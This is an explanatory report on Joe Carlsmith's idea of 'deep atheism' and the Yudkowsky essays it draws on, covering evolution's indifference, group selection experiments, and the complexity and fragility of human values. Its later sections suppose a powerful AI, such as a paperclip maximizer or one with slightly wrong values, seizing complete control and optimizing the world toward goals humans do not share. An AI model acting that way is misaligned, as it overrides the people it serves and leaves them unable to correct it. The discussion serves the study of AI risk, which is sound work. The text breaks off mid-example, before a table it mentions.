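# The Yudkowsky essays behind Carlsmith's "deep atheism"

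## What is "deep atheism", and which of Yudkowsky's essays does it come from?

Deep atheism is a fundamental mistrust of Nature and of bare intelligence, meaning intelligence considered apart from the goals it serves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith introduced the term on 4 January 2024 in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the second essay of his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He used it for an attitude he saw behind some of the fear of advanced AI, most clearly in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

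Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and stopped believing in God long before he wrote the essays that concern Carlsmith. Mainly between 2006 and 2009, he published a long series of linked essays about clear thinking, evolution, ethics and AI, at first on the blog Overcoming Bias. These essays are known as the Sequences and later came out as a book. The term "deep atheism" is Carlsmith's, as is the claim that one attitude runs through them.

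### Mistrust of Nature

Carlsmith contrasts deep atheism with what he calls shallow atheism, which simply denies the all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God of the traditional problem of evil. Carlsmith thinks giving up this God is the easy part. Many people who do still rely on something else much as a believer relies on God. His examples are parents, admired teachers, science as a tradition, a favourite theory and a community of like-minded people. The deep atheist extends this disbelief to these and to Nature as a whole.

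Carlsmith develops the idea through examples and never defines it strictly, as the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on deep atheism* (2025). Carlsmith does suggest that Yudkowsky might have arrived at it by combining shallow atheism, a determination to see the world as it is rather than as one would like it to be, and a rule of thumb about priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it.

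If a perfectly good God made everything, then whatever exists is probably good in some way, even when nobody can see how. Without that God, the fact that something exists is no evidence that it is good. Carlsmith thinks that claiming "this is good" is then like singling out one murder suspect from a million before there is any evidence. A detective who starts by asking whether that particular man did it has already made a mistake, because the prior probability of his guilt is one in a million. Similarly, on most views of ethics, only a few of the ways a thing could turn out are good, just as shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle. So the deep atheist expects, before looking, that a process with no good mind behind it will produce something blank, meaning neither good nor evil.

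This claim does not imply that the universe is malicious. After his brother's death, Yudkowsky wrote, "I do not believe the universe to be evil". A blank universe can still kill people, since nothing in it is arranged for their safety.

Carlsmith admits that the sandbox argument is far from rigorous. It depends on what one considers good. Someone who thinks a good state of affairs is simply one without suffering should consider the box of sand good, because sand does not suffer. The argument also mainly establishes a prior, and observation can quickly override priors. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but people can easily tell that they own one.

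Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky conflates refusing to let comfort decide what one believes with the factual judgement that a given parent, institution or natural process does not deserve trust. A person could be scrupulous about evidence and still conclude that their parents are sane and their civilization competent. Yudkowsky concluded otherwise, and Carlsmith complains that he often treats people who dispute this factual conclusion as if they had lapsed into wishful thinking. Constant vigilance also has downsides, and Carlsmith takes from the writer Kaj Sotala the point that the mere possibility of danger does not justify them. One has to weigh them against how likely the danger is.

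### Mistrust of intelligence

The other half of the definition is more surprising, since Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to be able to steer the world in any direction. He denies that intelligence by itself determines a good direction. Stating this precisely requires some terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

A utility function scores possible outcomes, and theorists use it to represent what an agent wants. U(o) is the score of outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes action a. The expected utility of an action is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, and an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

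The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose utility function U is the number of paperclips. Given a choice between ten paperclips for certain and an even chance of thirty or none, it takes the gamble, which yields fifteen on average. More intelligence would make the AI better at getting paperclips, by giving it better estimates of P and more actions to choose from, but would not change U. The AI would still want only paperclips.

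An agent's terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental values are the things it wants as a means to something else. For most parents, a child's happiness is a terminal value and the money for school fees is an instrumental one. The paperclip maximizer has a single terminal value but would have many instrumental ones, such as steel, electricity, money, and perhaps a thorough knowledge of human psychology. An agent can often revise its instrumental values by thinking, since it may learn that some means does not work. But in Yudkowsky's view, as Carlsmith presents it, thinking never produces a new terminal value from facts alone. Carlsmith traces this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason a slave of the passions.

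Some philosophers reject this picture. Non-naturalist moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anybody wants and are not facts of natural science. If every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths and act on them, a clever enough paperclip maximizer would give up paperclips on its own. Carlsmith observes that few realists go so far. Most allow that an AI might know what is good and not care, just as a person can be convinced that they ought to give money to charity and still keep it. Under this weaker realism, the danger remains. Only the strong version, in which knowing what is good motivates a mind to pursue it, conflicts with the mistrust of intelligence. It predicts that very intelligent minds of quite different origins will come to agree about morality, as they would about arithmetic, and experience could refute that prediction.

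The deep atheist can still trust values that already exist. Evolution produced creatures who care about love, friendship and pleasure, and a person who shares those concerns can use intelligence to pursue them. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky as trusting his own values in this way, and also those of other people, though with many complaints about human folly. In his next essay, Carlsmith called Yudkowsky a paradigmatic deep atheist and himself a shallow one, sympathetic to much of the view.

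### The four essays and Carlsmith's use of them

Four essays from the Sequences set out the outlook most directly. In order of date:

- Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007), from the beginning of November 2007, argues that the maker of living things is natural selection, a process with no mind, no foresight and no kindness.
- *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), of 17 July 2008, is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky explains how a loveless process could produce creatures that love, and why their values look special only from the inside.
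- In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), of 4 October 2008, he argues that the laws of physics rule out no horror on the ground that it would be too horrible, human extinction included.
- *Value is Fragile* (2009), of 29 January 2009, holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail.

The first of these essays drew an objection almost at once. *Evolution as God?*, posted on the blog Liberty Corner on 2 November 2007, quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of evolution with God and asked where matter and the laws of physics had come from. This objection is to shallow atheism, and it hardly touches the part of the essay that matters for Carlsmith, because a God who made the laws of physics and then left natural selection to run would answer the blogger's question without making the outcome any kinder.

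Carlsmith uses the four essays unevenly. He quotes the central claim of *Value is Fragile* in full near the end of his essay, where he turns from Nature to AI, and a later essay in his series discusses the fragility of value at length. Yudkowsky wrote that this claim relied on more of his earlier blogging than any other single statement, so it is a reasonable choice for anyone quoting him only once.

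Carlsmith takes two examples from *An Alien God*. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive, and old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. He credits both to Yudkowsky without naming the essay in his text. The wasps suggest that *An Alien God* is the source, because Yudkowsky quotes Darwin there as saying that no benevolent God would have designed such a creature, and Carlsmith quotes more of the same passage in a footnote. The elephants are weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky used them again in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*.

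There is no good evidence that Carlsmith drew on the other two essays, *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* and *Beyond the Reach of God*. His text names neither, and no post from his series appears in LessWrong's lists of posts and comments that link to them, though those lists might not include links to copies on other websites. The list for *Beyond the Reach of God* does include a comment that a reader left under Carlsmith's essay in March 2024. The reader had already been an atheist for years before finding Yudkowsky's essay, felt that it drove home something new, and thought that Carlsmith had at last put it into words.

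In that essay, Yudkowsky complains that many atheists "still think as if certain things are not allowed". This is very nearly Carlsmith's distinction between shallow and deep atheism, made fifteen years earlier. It is fair to read the essay as a statement of deep atheism, but no one can show that Carlsmith got the idea from it.

Much of what Carlsmith does quote comes from elsewhere. He thinks Yudkowsky is most powerful on death, and quotes at length from Yudkowsky's piece about his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen. He also cites something Yudkowsky wrote at seventeen, about a decade before the Sequences. From the fiction he takes a version of Harry Potter who never felt able to rely on his parents' judgement, and the aliens of "Three Worlds Collide", who eat their own children and consider it the essence of goodness. He also quotes the line "You are not safe. Ever" without naming its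 source, which is probably Yudkowsky's *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, from May 2008. That essay is more about losing faith in one's teachers and methods than about the cosmos.

Carlsmith checked one of Yudkowsky's examples, the claim that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". In Wade's paper, Carlsmith found that the small-population beetles ate fewer of the young on average than the control group did, and he found nothing about females. A reader replied that the populations varied, and that some did become more cannibalistic than the controls. So Yudkowsky's example holds for some of the populations, but without the detail about females.

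### Objections to the name

Several people have told Nielsen that the term is a misnomer, because it describes the character of the universe rather than a view about God. He largely agrees. Someone who believes fervently in a cruel or chaotic God, or in a loving God who offers the only refuge from a hostile creation, would be a deep atheist but not an atheist. His real-life example is the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who came to fear after his wife's death that God existed and was not good. His opposite example is Albert Einstein, who did not believe in a personal God but was extremely confident that the universe is orderly and knowable. When Nielsen announced his notes, he wrote that deep atheism is "not really a religious term". The best substitute he could think of was "cosmic pessimist", which he did not much like either, and he kept Carlsmith's phrase partly because it brings out the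 connection with religion.

The objection works well against the short definition, because Lewis in his grief qualifies as a deep atheist if the term just means a fundamental mistrust of Nature. It works less well against Carlsmith's longer account, which includes shallow atheism and derives the mistrust from the absence of any good mind at the foundation of things. Lewis was afraid of a mind, whereas Yudkowsky describes a world with nobody in charge. "Pessimist" does not capture that view, since a pessimist expects bad outcomes and Carlsmith's deep atheist, before looking at the evidence, expects outcomes that are neither good nor bad.

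A commenter on LessWrong objected to the name, arguing that deep atheism is closer to theism than shallow atheism is. The commenter considers trust and distrust social emotions, so anyone who feels either towards Nature is treating Nature as a person. On this view, deep atheism only replaces a good parent with a bad one. A deeper atheism would stop attributing thoughts and desires to things that lack them, and would extend this approach to governments, corporations, AI systems and eventually the human mind.

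Carlsmith's prose invites this, since he writes of Nature as a terrible mother who eats her babies. But people also distrust ladders and weather forecasts, and mean only that they would not rely on them. Read that way, deep atheism is an estimate of how often an undirected process, or an intelligence with arbitrary goals, will produce something good. *An Alien God* largely warns against the error the commenter has in mind. In it, Yudkowsky imagines pleading with evolution to let the elephant die without pain, and breaks off because "There's no one to argue with."

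## What do the essays say about the universe and evolution?

Pleading for the elephant is useless because there is nobody to hear it. *Beyond the Reach of God*, which came eleven months after *An Alien God*, extends this thought from evolution to the laws of physics and the course of human history. By then Yudkowsky believed he had been badly wrong about the future. He traced the error to a feeling, which he had never stated as a belief, that everything would be all right in the end, and he devised a thought experiment to rid himself of it.

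As a child, Yudkowsky took for granted that God would step in once things became horrible enough, just as a loving parent wouldn't let a car run over a toddler. He didn't expect God to fetch him lemonade from the refrigerator, since good parents let children do things for themselves. The thought experiment describes a world where nobody would step in, however horrible things became.

### A world that runs only on its rules

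It uses the Game of Life, a simulated universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. Life runs on a grid of square cells, each of them live or dead, and each with eight neighbours. All the cells change together, one step at a time:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

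If the grid contains only two live cells, side by side, each has one live neighbour, so both die. No dead cell touches more than two live ones, so nothing comes alive and the grid stays empty. With three live cells in a row, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the two end cells die. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours and come alive, so the row becomes a column, then a row again, and so on forever. The outcomes differ only because of how many live neighbours each cell has.

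The Game of Life is simple, but on a large enough grid it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Yudkowsky concludes that it could contain a creature that thinks and feels, which assumes that the right computation is enough for a mind. Suppose the rules lead to somebody torturing this creature endlessly. If God is watching, he can alter the computer's transistors, but he cannot change what follows mathematically from the starting pattern and the rules. He could keep the doomed pair of cells alive on the screen, but the screen would then no longer show the Game of Life, and it would still be true that the pair dies under Life's rules.

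Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine living inside that mathematical answer. Conscious prey might evolve there, along with conscious wolves that eat them and never suspect they are doing wrong. People would fall ill because viruses had evolved too, and they would learn nothing from the illness. A Genghis Khan could kill a million people and live more happily than most. His victims might call for help, but it would come only if the right cells happened to be live. Yudkowsky then suggests that this world resembles our own.

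The comparison gives a clear picture of a universe without supervision, so that people can check which of their beliefs implicitly depend on a supervisor. It serves this purpose whether or not a merely mathematical creature really suffers. Yudkowsky thinks many atheists hold such beliefs. They may feel that modern democracies could never legalize torture, or that no technology could do enough harm to outweigh all the good technology has done so far. He once felt the same way about human extinction. He even includes the belief that a rational person who fully understands a danger must be able to find a way out, since a twelfth-century peasant could have understood everything about death and still died.

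His historical example is weaker. If Adolf Hitler's parents had conceived a child an hour earlier, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg. Many people reply that somebody else would have taken Hitler's place and the Second World War would have happened much as it did. Yudkowsky suspects they cannot accept that so many deaths depended on something so small. That may be true of some of them, but he bases his view that Hitler's personality mostly drove events only on his own reading. A historian could disagree by pointing to the state of Germany in the 1930s, without believing in a just universe.

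### Possible harm and probable harm

A disaster that no law of nature forbids is possible, but it may still be very unlikely. No law forbids twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, yet the chance is about one in a million. Yudkowsky mostly respects this difference. He writes that people who cannot picture even one lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens are not ready to argue about probabilities, so he treats the thought experiment as a step before the estimate, not a substitute for it. But he sometimes overstates the point, as when he writes that "absolutely anything, good or bad, will happen". Physics rules out a great deal, and much of what it allows hardly ever happens. The laws of physics don't specifically protect toddlers from cars, but most toddlers still grow up because they have parents and cars have brakes. These protections can fail, and we have to observe the world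 to learn how often they do.

Carlsmith makes the same distinction between openness to any truth and evidence about what deserves trust. He agrees with Yudkowsky about much of the evidence, since death and disease are real dangers. But he doubts that everyone should therefore check everything for themselves. Checking takes effort, and it helps only when the person checking is likely to do better than whoever they would otherwise trust.

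As a rough formula for these conditions, checking is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than c. Here p is the probability that the trusted source has missed a danger, q is the chance that one's own check would catch it and prevent the harm, L is the loss avoided, and c is the burden of checking. The thought experiment shows only that p is above zero. For human extinction, L is so large that a small p may be enough, but if q is close to zero, as it was for the peasant, vigilance achieves almost nothing.

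Openness can also do harm. Many of Yudkowsky's readers like the saying that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. Carlsmith points out that enduring a fact is different from enduring the knowledge of it, and that such knowledge has broken some people.

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky advises readers who value happiness above everything to think about their lack of protection just long enough to take a few precautions: wearing a seatbelt, buying health insurance, perhaps giving money to reduce the risk of extinction, and signing up for cryonics (being frozen after death in the hope of later revival). He reserves the grimmer meditation for people who intend to work on a problem where a single failure is fatal. The essay is therefore more moderate about the cost of vigilance than the passages Carlsmith objects to, in which a person cannot begin to grow as a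 rationalist without losing trust in other people's sanity.

Nielsen answers deep atheism with a position he calls "optimistic cosmism". He accepts that the universe at large looks indifferent or even hostile, but he finds it astonishing that tiny physical systems such as human beings can make parts of it safe. Several billion people, for example, will learn to read, have enough to eat for most of their lives, and live past seventy. This safety depends on features our universe might easily have lacked. Its laws allow stable systems that repair and copy themselves, and some of those systems can discover simple theories that let them control their surroundings. Immune systems and courts of law are examples of the resulting protection.

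Nielsen notes that nobody could wonder how friendly the universe is if it were too hostile to contain them. He takes our existence as a sign of its friendliness. But our survival so far is limited evidence about our prospects, because any civilization able to look back will find that it has survived, whether its prospects are good or bad. He also has doubts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis holds, roughly, that many civilizations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If so, the features of the universe that let people build safe places would also let them destroy those places. Nielsen says that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his habitual optimism.

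Yudkowsky ends close to Nielsen's view, since both think safe places are possible. People cannot change physics, Yudkowsky writes, but they could arrange matter to include guardrails and padding, at least in the part of the future they can still affect. Children there might burn a finger but would never be killed by a car. A superintelligence could cope with problems that leave no room for mistakes. But somebody has to build this safer world from inside the present one, where nothing matches the problems to the skill of the people facing them. Nielsen emphasizes how many safe places already exist, while Yudkowsky worries about a task that allows no second try.

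### The blind idiot god

*Beyond the Reach of God* describes a universe with no maker who cares what happens in it. Natural selection shaped living things, and in *An Alien God* Yudkowsky compares it to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. It is blind because it cannot look ahead, and an idiot because it has no mind.

A gene becomes more common when its effects leave more copies of it in the next generation, including copies passed on by relatives. Suppose a gene leads an animal to give up one unit of food so that its brother gets three. The brother has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the same gene, so on average the copies gain one and a half units and lose one, and the gene can spread. A gene does not spread merely because it helps others. A rattlesnake's rattle can benefit hikers, but it became common because snakes that had it left more young, perhaps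 because larger animals avoided stepping on them.

This also explains why living things seem designed to defeat each other. Foxes have bodies suited to catching rabbits, and rabbits have bodies suited to escaping foxes, whereas nobody builds a toaster with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away. Fox genes compete with other fox genes and rabbit genes with other rabbit genes, without a single designer who would have to choose between the two goals.

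The lack of mercy has the same cause. An ichneumon wasp would lose almost nothing by numbing the caterpillar it paralyses, and an elephant that has lost its last teeth could die at once without leaving fewer calves. A person would see this as a strong reason to be kind, but a gene spreads only if it brings a reproductive benefit, and a wasp whose prey feels no pain has no more young than any other wasp.

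The human eye illustrates evolution's lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells lie at the back of the retina, behind the nerves that carry their signals. Those nerves pass back through the retina to reach the brain, leaving a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas that face the right way. An engineer could turn the cells around and reroute the nerves in one revision, but no single mutation does both. An animal with only one of these changes would be blind and would leave few descendants in which the other could appear.

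Evolution is still powerful. Yudkowsky says it is closer to a god than to pure chance, since small differences in reproduction add up. Suppose one animal in ten thousand carries a gene that gives it one per cent more offspring than the rest. If that advantage stays constant and luck plays no part, about two thirds of the animals will carry the gene after a thousand generations.

Yudkowsky picked the wasp and the elephant to make his point, so they can't show how much of nature is cruel. He himself complains about people who pick their examples when they argue for a designer. His conclusion depends more on how natural selection works, where suffering matters only when it affects how many genes get passed on. Selection also favours kindness when kindness leaves more copies of those genes.

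### Wade's beetles and Muir's hens

A few days later, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky described some biologists who had expected more harmony from evolution. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But the rabbits that restrained foxes spare feed everyone's cubs, including those of foxes that breed as fast as they can. A gene for restraint can spread only if C/B < F, where C is what the restrained fox loses, B is what its neighbours gain, and F is the average relatedness between neighbours. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours gain four, C/B is a quarter, so neighbours must on average be more closely related than half-siblings.

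Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which restraint lowers an animal's fitness by three per cent, and all-altruist groups do twice as well as selfish groups. In groups of 25, altruists and selfish animals coexist. Selfishness takes over completely if the groups have 50 members or the fitness loss rises to six per cent.

Michael Wade deliberately created favourable conditions for group selection. He kept flour beetles in separate populations and repeatedly bred from those with the most adults in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. After nine rounds, the populations selected to be large averaged 178 beetles and those selected to be small averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). Yudkowsky wrote that the small populations had become small through cannibalism. He thought this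 was obvious in hindsight, because selection for small populations would "of course" favour beetles that ate others' young over beetles that restrained their own breeding.

As Carlsmith found, the averages in Wade's 1976 paper do not support this. They show about as much cannibalism in the small populations as in those selected for large population size. Wade was surprised too, because the small populations on average equalled or bettered the controls on the traits that should raise numbers, yet had far fewer adults. He explained this by looking at each population separately, and wrote that there were many ways to achieve a low population size. Some populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or were less fertile.

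Goldsby and colleagues give an account closer to Yudkowsky's. They report more cannibalism under selection for small groups and less under selection for large ones, but they give no rates, and their account does not match the similar averages that Carlsmith found for the two treatments. They may have meant different measurements. Wade's own explanation of his 1976 results is safer to rely on, and it undermines the words "of course". Lower fertility is close to the outcome that Yudkowsky ruled out, although it is not deliberate restraint. His broader lesson is better supported, since selection for small populations did produce cannibalism in some of them, which the biologists who hoped for restraint had not considered.

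Selection on groups can also have results that people like. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14 Group Selection in the Laboratory*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing advocate of group selection, describes an experiment in which the animal breeder William Muir tried to produce hens that laid more eggs. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell because the best layers were bullies that held back their cage-mates. After six generations, the hens were killing one another. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations and the birds were peaceful.

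Yudkowsky thinks the conditions for this kind of selection are too extreme to be common in nature. Wilson replies that groups in these experiments form much as they might in the wild. Either way, Muir was selecting for egg production, and the hens' peacefulness was a by-product.

### How an unloving process made creatures that love

Human love is also a by-product, in Yudkowsky's account. Evolution has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why people do not simply want genetic fitness. A creature that did would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat only because it had worked out that food helps its genes spread. It would not starve for lack of hunger, because it would know that animals that do not eat die. Grandmothers would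 look after the children, then kill themselves once they themselves became a drain on the family.

People are nothing like this, because brains evolved long before anyone could understand fitness. An animal cannot work out that sugary food in autumn becomes fat, which keeps it alive through winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. But its genes can build a brain that enjoys sweet things, and the animal only has to learn where to find apples. Animals also evolved rewards for sex, helping siblings and driving off rivals. Each reward followed soon after the behaviour and was linked to reproduction only in the long run.

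When human ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding the brain, which selection cannot do in one step, just as it cannot turn the backward-facing retina around. So people invented condoms and sweets, which satisfy the old drives without serving the reproductive purpose they evolved for. People are adaptation-executers, meaning that they act on the drives evolution gave them rather than aiming to spread their genes. Yudkowsky writes that one goal had broken into "a thousand shards of desire". This mismatch later became a precedent in arguments about how AI training might go wrong.

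*The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* applies this explanation to love. One speaker repeatedly asks how something so cruel could have produced love, and the other answers that there is no mystery. Mothers love their children because the children carry their genes. Adoptive mothers feel the same love because the drive operates whether or not a child shares their genes. Friendship developed because allies were valuable when people repeatedly exchanged help. True friendship goes further because people can often tell a devoted friend from a calculating one, and they give their own devotion only to the devoted friend.

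The explanation is less convincing for the questioner's next example, Mohandas Gandhi, who tried to serve people whether or not they served him. The other speaker replies that humans evolved to argue about what should be done, and that Gandhi believed certain complicated answers to that question and acted on them. The questioner objects that this could explain any behaviour. The objection is good by Yudkowsky's own standard, because he wrote in *An Alien God* that a theory is only as strong as what it prohibits. The other speaker then sketches a chain of causes in which moral argument, together with empathy, a sense of fairness and a liking for simple principles, leads to the rule that one should not hurt people. The speaker adds that Gandhi must have had causes of some kind unless he was magic, which is true but does not show that the speaker has found the right ones.

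The questioner then asks why evolution produced love and beauty when it might have produced creatures that admired hatred. The answer is that this looks like a remarkable coincidence only to someone who already prefers love. Evolution gave people the values they use to judge how well things turned out, and the child-eating aliens of Yudkowsky's fiction could marvel at their own origins in the same way. The two speakers eventually agree that love is a "moral miracle", wonderful by the standards that evolution happened to produce but not physically surprising.

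Yudkowsky uses flowers to answer moral realists who might say that evolution gave people an ability to perceive what is really good, much as it gave them eyes. Flowers evolved to attract bees, and people may have evolved to like them because healthy flowers are a sign of fertile land. Yudkowsky argues that it would be too great a coincidence if flowers were also beautiful by some standard independent of all minds. This argument works only if that standard played no part in evolution. Evolution can explain why people can count, since ancestors who miscounted predators were more likely to die. A realist needs a similar explanation of why perceiving moral truth would have helped anyone reproduce. Carlsmith thinks defenders of the most popular kind of non-naturalist realism cannot give one, because they hold that moral truths have no influence on nature.

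In the dialogue, Yudkowsky treats this history as a reason for wonder rather than despair. Love had to start from something that was not love, just as life had to start from something that was not alive. At the end, he imagines children in the far future asking how they came to be able to love. Their parents tell them that they were made that way by people who already loved, and that only the first people who loved were made by something that did not love.

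## Why would a small error in values ruin the future?

*Value is Fragile*, published six months after *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, is about what happens if the minds that shape the future inherit human values with a part missing. It combines two theses that are easy to confuse. Complexity of value is the thesis that no short rule captures what humans want. Fragility of value is the thesis that a future optimized for nearly everything humans want can lose almost all its worth if one part is left out or distorted.

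Complexity and fragility don't always go together. A phone number is short, but LessWrong's entry *Complexity of value* points out that dialling nine of its ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. A shopping list of two hundred items contains much more information, yet a shopper who forgets one item still comes home with nearly everything.

### Complexity of value

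Yudkowsky defines the thesis in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A program that prints a million ones fits on a single line, while one that prints the results of a million coin flips must contain more or less the whole list. In his own entry, also called *Complexity of value* and last edited in 2016, he claims that an AI's goals would need to contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptably right things without looking at humans any further. This goes beyond the claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible. If the right goal fit on a page of code, a good AI might be little harder to build than a bad one.

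Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, fairness and adventure. He argues that shortening the list by treating some items as means to others works only for a weak optimizer. Freedom, for example, tends to make people happy, so an AI that can only nudge society might well give people a little more freedom in order to make them happier. An AI with complete control could produce more happiness by making a huge number of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks that future lacks something must value freedom for itself.

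Even a single value takes a long time to specify. Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. Each proposal fails because of a preference that nobody could have inferred from the earlier answers.

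Yudkowsky's more general argument is that short programs are much rarer than long strings, so most strings have no short description. He writes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a thousand bytes will compress to 990 bytes, and the true fraction is below one in 10²⁴. But the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random. The digits of pi, for example, look patternless but have a short description. Yudkowsky allows that a fairly simple program might find human values by rerunning evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. He excludes this method because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis therefore concerns methods that people could feasibly and acceptably use.

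It also allows for a short instruction to learn what humans value. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a much shorter version of his paper "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", Yudkowsky wrote that the problem can be solved, but not simply. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

Complex values don't guarantee a complex future, as Wei Dai argued on LessWrong in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). Suppose someone cares about a hundred things, and one planet's resources are enough to satisfy ninety-nine of them completely. An optimizer with a whole galaxy would satisfy those and then devote nearly everything else to the hundredth.

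### Three minds with one value missing

*Value is Fragile* describes three minds that have almost all human values. The first has no sense of boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever.

Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not share human boredom, though many people reply that boredom is useful and so any successful mind would have it. His argument relies on the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Suppose a mind has a million turns, and each new experience is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Once it has found an experience worth 0.999, it loses about half a point on average by trying something new. It has one chance in a thousand of finding something better, by 0.0005 on average, so its expected gain over a million turns is also about half a point. From then on, exploring no longer raises its expected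 total. The mind will typically get there after about a thousand tries and spend the other 99.9 per cent of its turns repeating the best experience it has found. Humans go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of how they evolved. Some readers objected that competition keeps changing which option is best, so minds with rivals would have to keep exploring. That seems right, and the example works best for a mind that has no rivals left.

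Another mind wants the feelings humans enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Philosophers call a device that supplies such feelings an experience machine. Yudkowsky also imagines the opposite, an AI that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

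The last case is the most convincing, because friendship, pleasure and adventure arguably need somebody to experience them. It is less obvious that endless happy repetition would be worth almost nothing. In *An even deeper atheism* (11 January 2024), Carlsmith writes that he is no fan of experience machines but thinks it would be worth giving up a lot to get them instead of paperclips.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible loss would be fatal, but he grants that "not every single blow will shatter all value". He gives no examples of harmless losses, so the essay doesn't indicate how common the fatal ones are.

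### The charge of parochialism

Yudkowsky also answers an imagined critic who finds this concern for human values provincial. The critic pictures a galaxy full of beings who are nothing like humans and are deeply interested in their own goals, and sees no reason to impose human prejudices on them. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, and that this is what the future looks like if things go right. But the wish for strange and varied minds is itself a value that only some humans hold. A paperclip maximizer doesn't hold it and wouldn't try to create such a galaxy. Changing human values for the better also requires a standard of what is better, which Yudkowsky thinks exists only in human brains.

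This is a good answer to anyone who would be disappointed by a universe of paperclips. The claim that the standard exists only in human brains is harder to defend, because other species may have evolved something similar. The economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, commented that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values, or whether good values would become rare only in the stage after ours.

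Yudkowsky referred him to the "moral miracle" of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, which explains why humans approve of their own origins but not how good the values that come next will be. Yudkowsky's estimates in the same discussion are more helpful. He thought an evolved alien species would have a high probability of feeling something like pleasure and pain, a medium probability of humanlike boredom and a low probability of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he put these probabilities at medium, low and low. A reader complained that he had given no reasons. The estimates also fit poorly with his claim that any future without detailed inheritance from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth, since evolved aliens who enjoy their lives would have inherited nothing from human morals.

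### Extremal Goodhart

Three imagined minds can't show that small errors in values are dangerous in general. Carlsmith says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In the extremal version, two measures agree in ordinary cases but diverge when an optimizer pushes one of them to its maximum.

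*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts extremal Goodhart with regressional Goodhart, where the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated throughout. For example, the student with the best exam result probably had some luck and is a little less able than the result suggests. Statistics can correct for that. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the optimizer leaves the range where the correlation held, and behaviour can change sharply.

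Carlsmith imagines a powerful AI whose values are slightly wrong. Its utility function agrees with the true one in familiar situations, but the AI searches far beyond them for the outcome that scores highest on its own function. If the two functions are unrelated in those unfamiliar cases, the outcome it picks will on average be no better than a random arrangement of matter. He adds that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

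An example invented for this report, not taken from Yudkowsky or his critics, shows how much depends on that. Somebody has 100 units of resources to divide among ten goods, including freedom, and the best division gives each good ten units. An AI has the right goals except that it ignores freedom, so with complete control it would give freedom nothing and the other nine goods 11.1 units each. If the true value of a division is the product of the ten amounts, it falls to zero. If it is the sum of their square roots, it falls from 31.6 to 30.0, or about 5 per cent. The table shows the value left when the AI has moved only some of freedom's ten units to the other goods.

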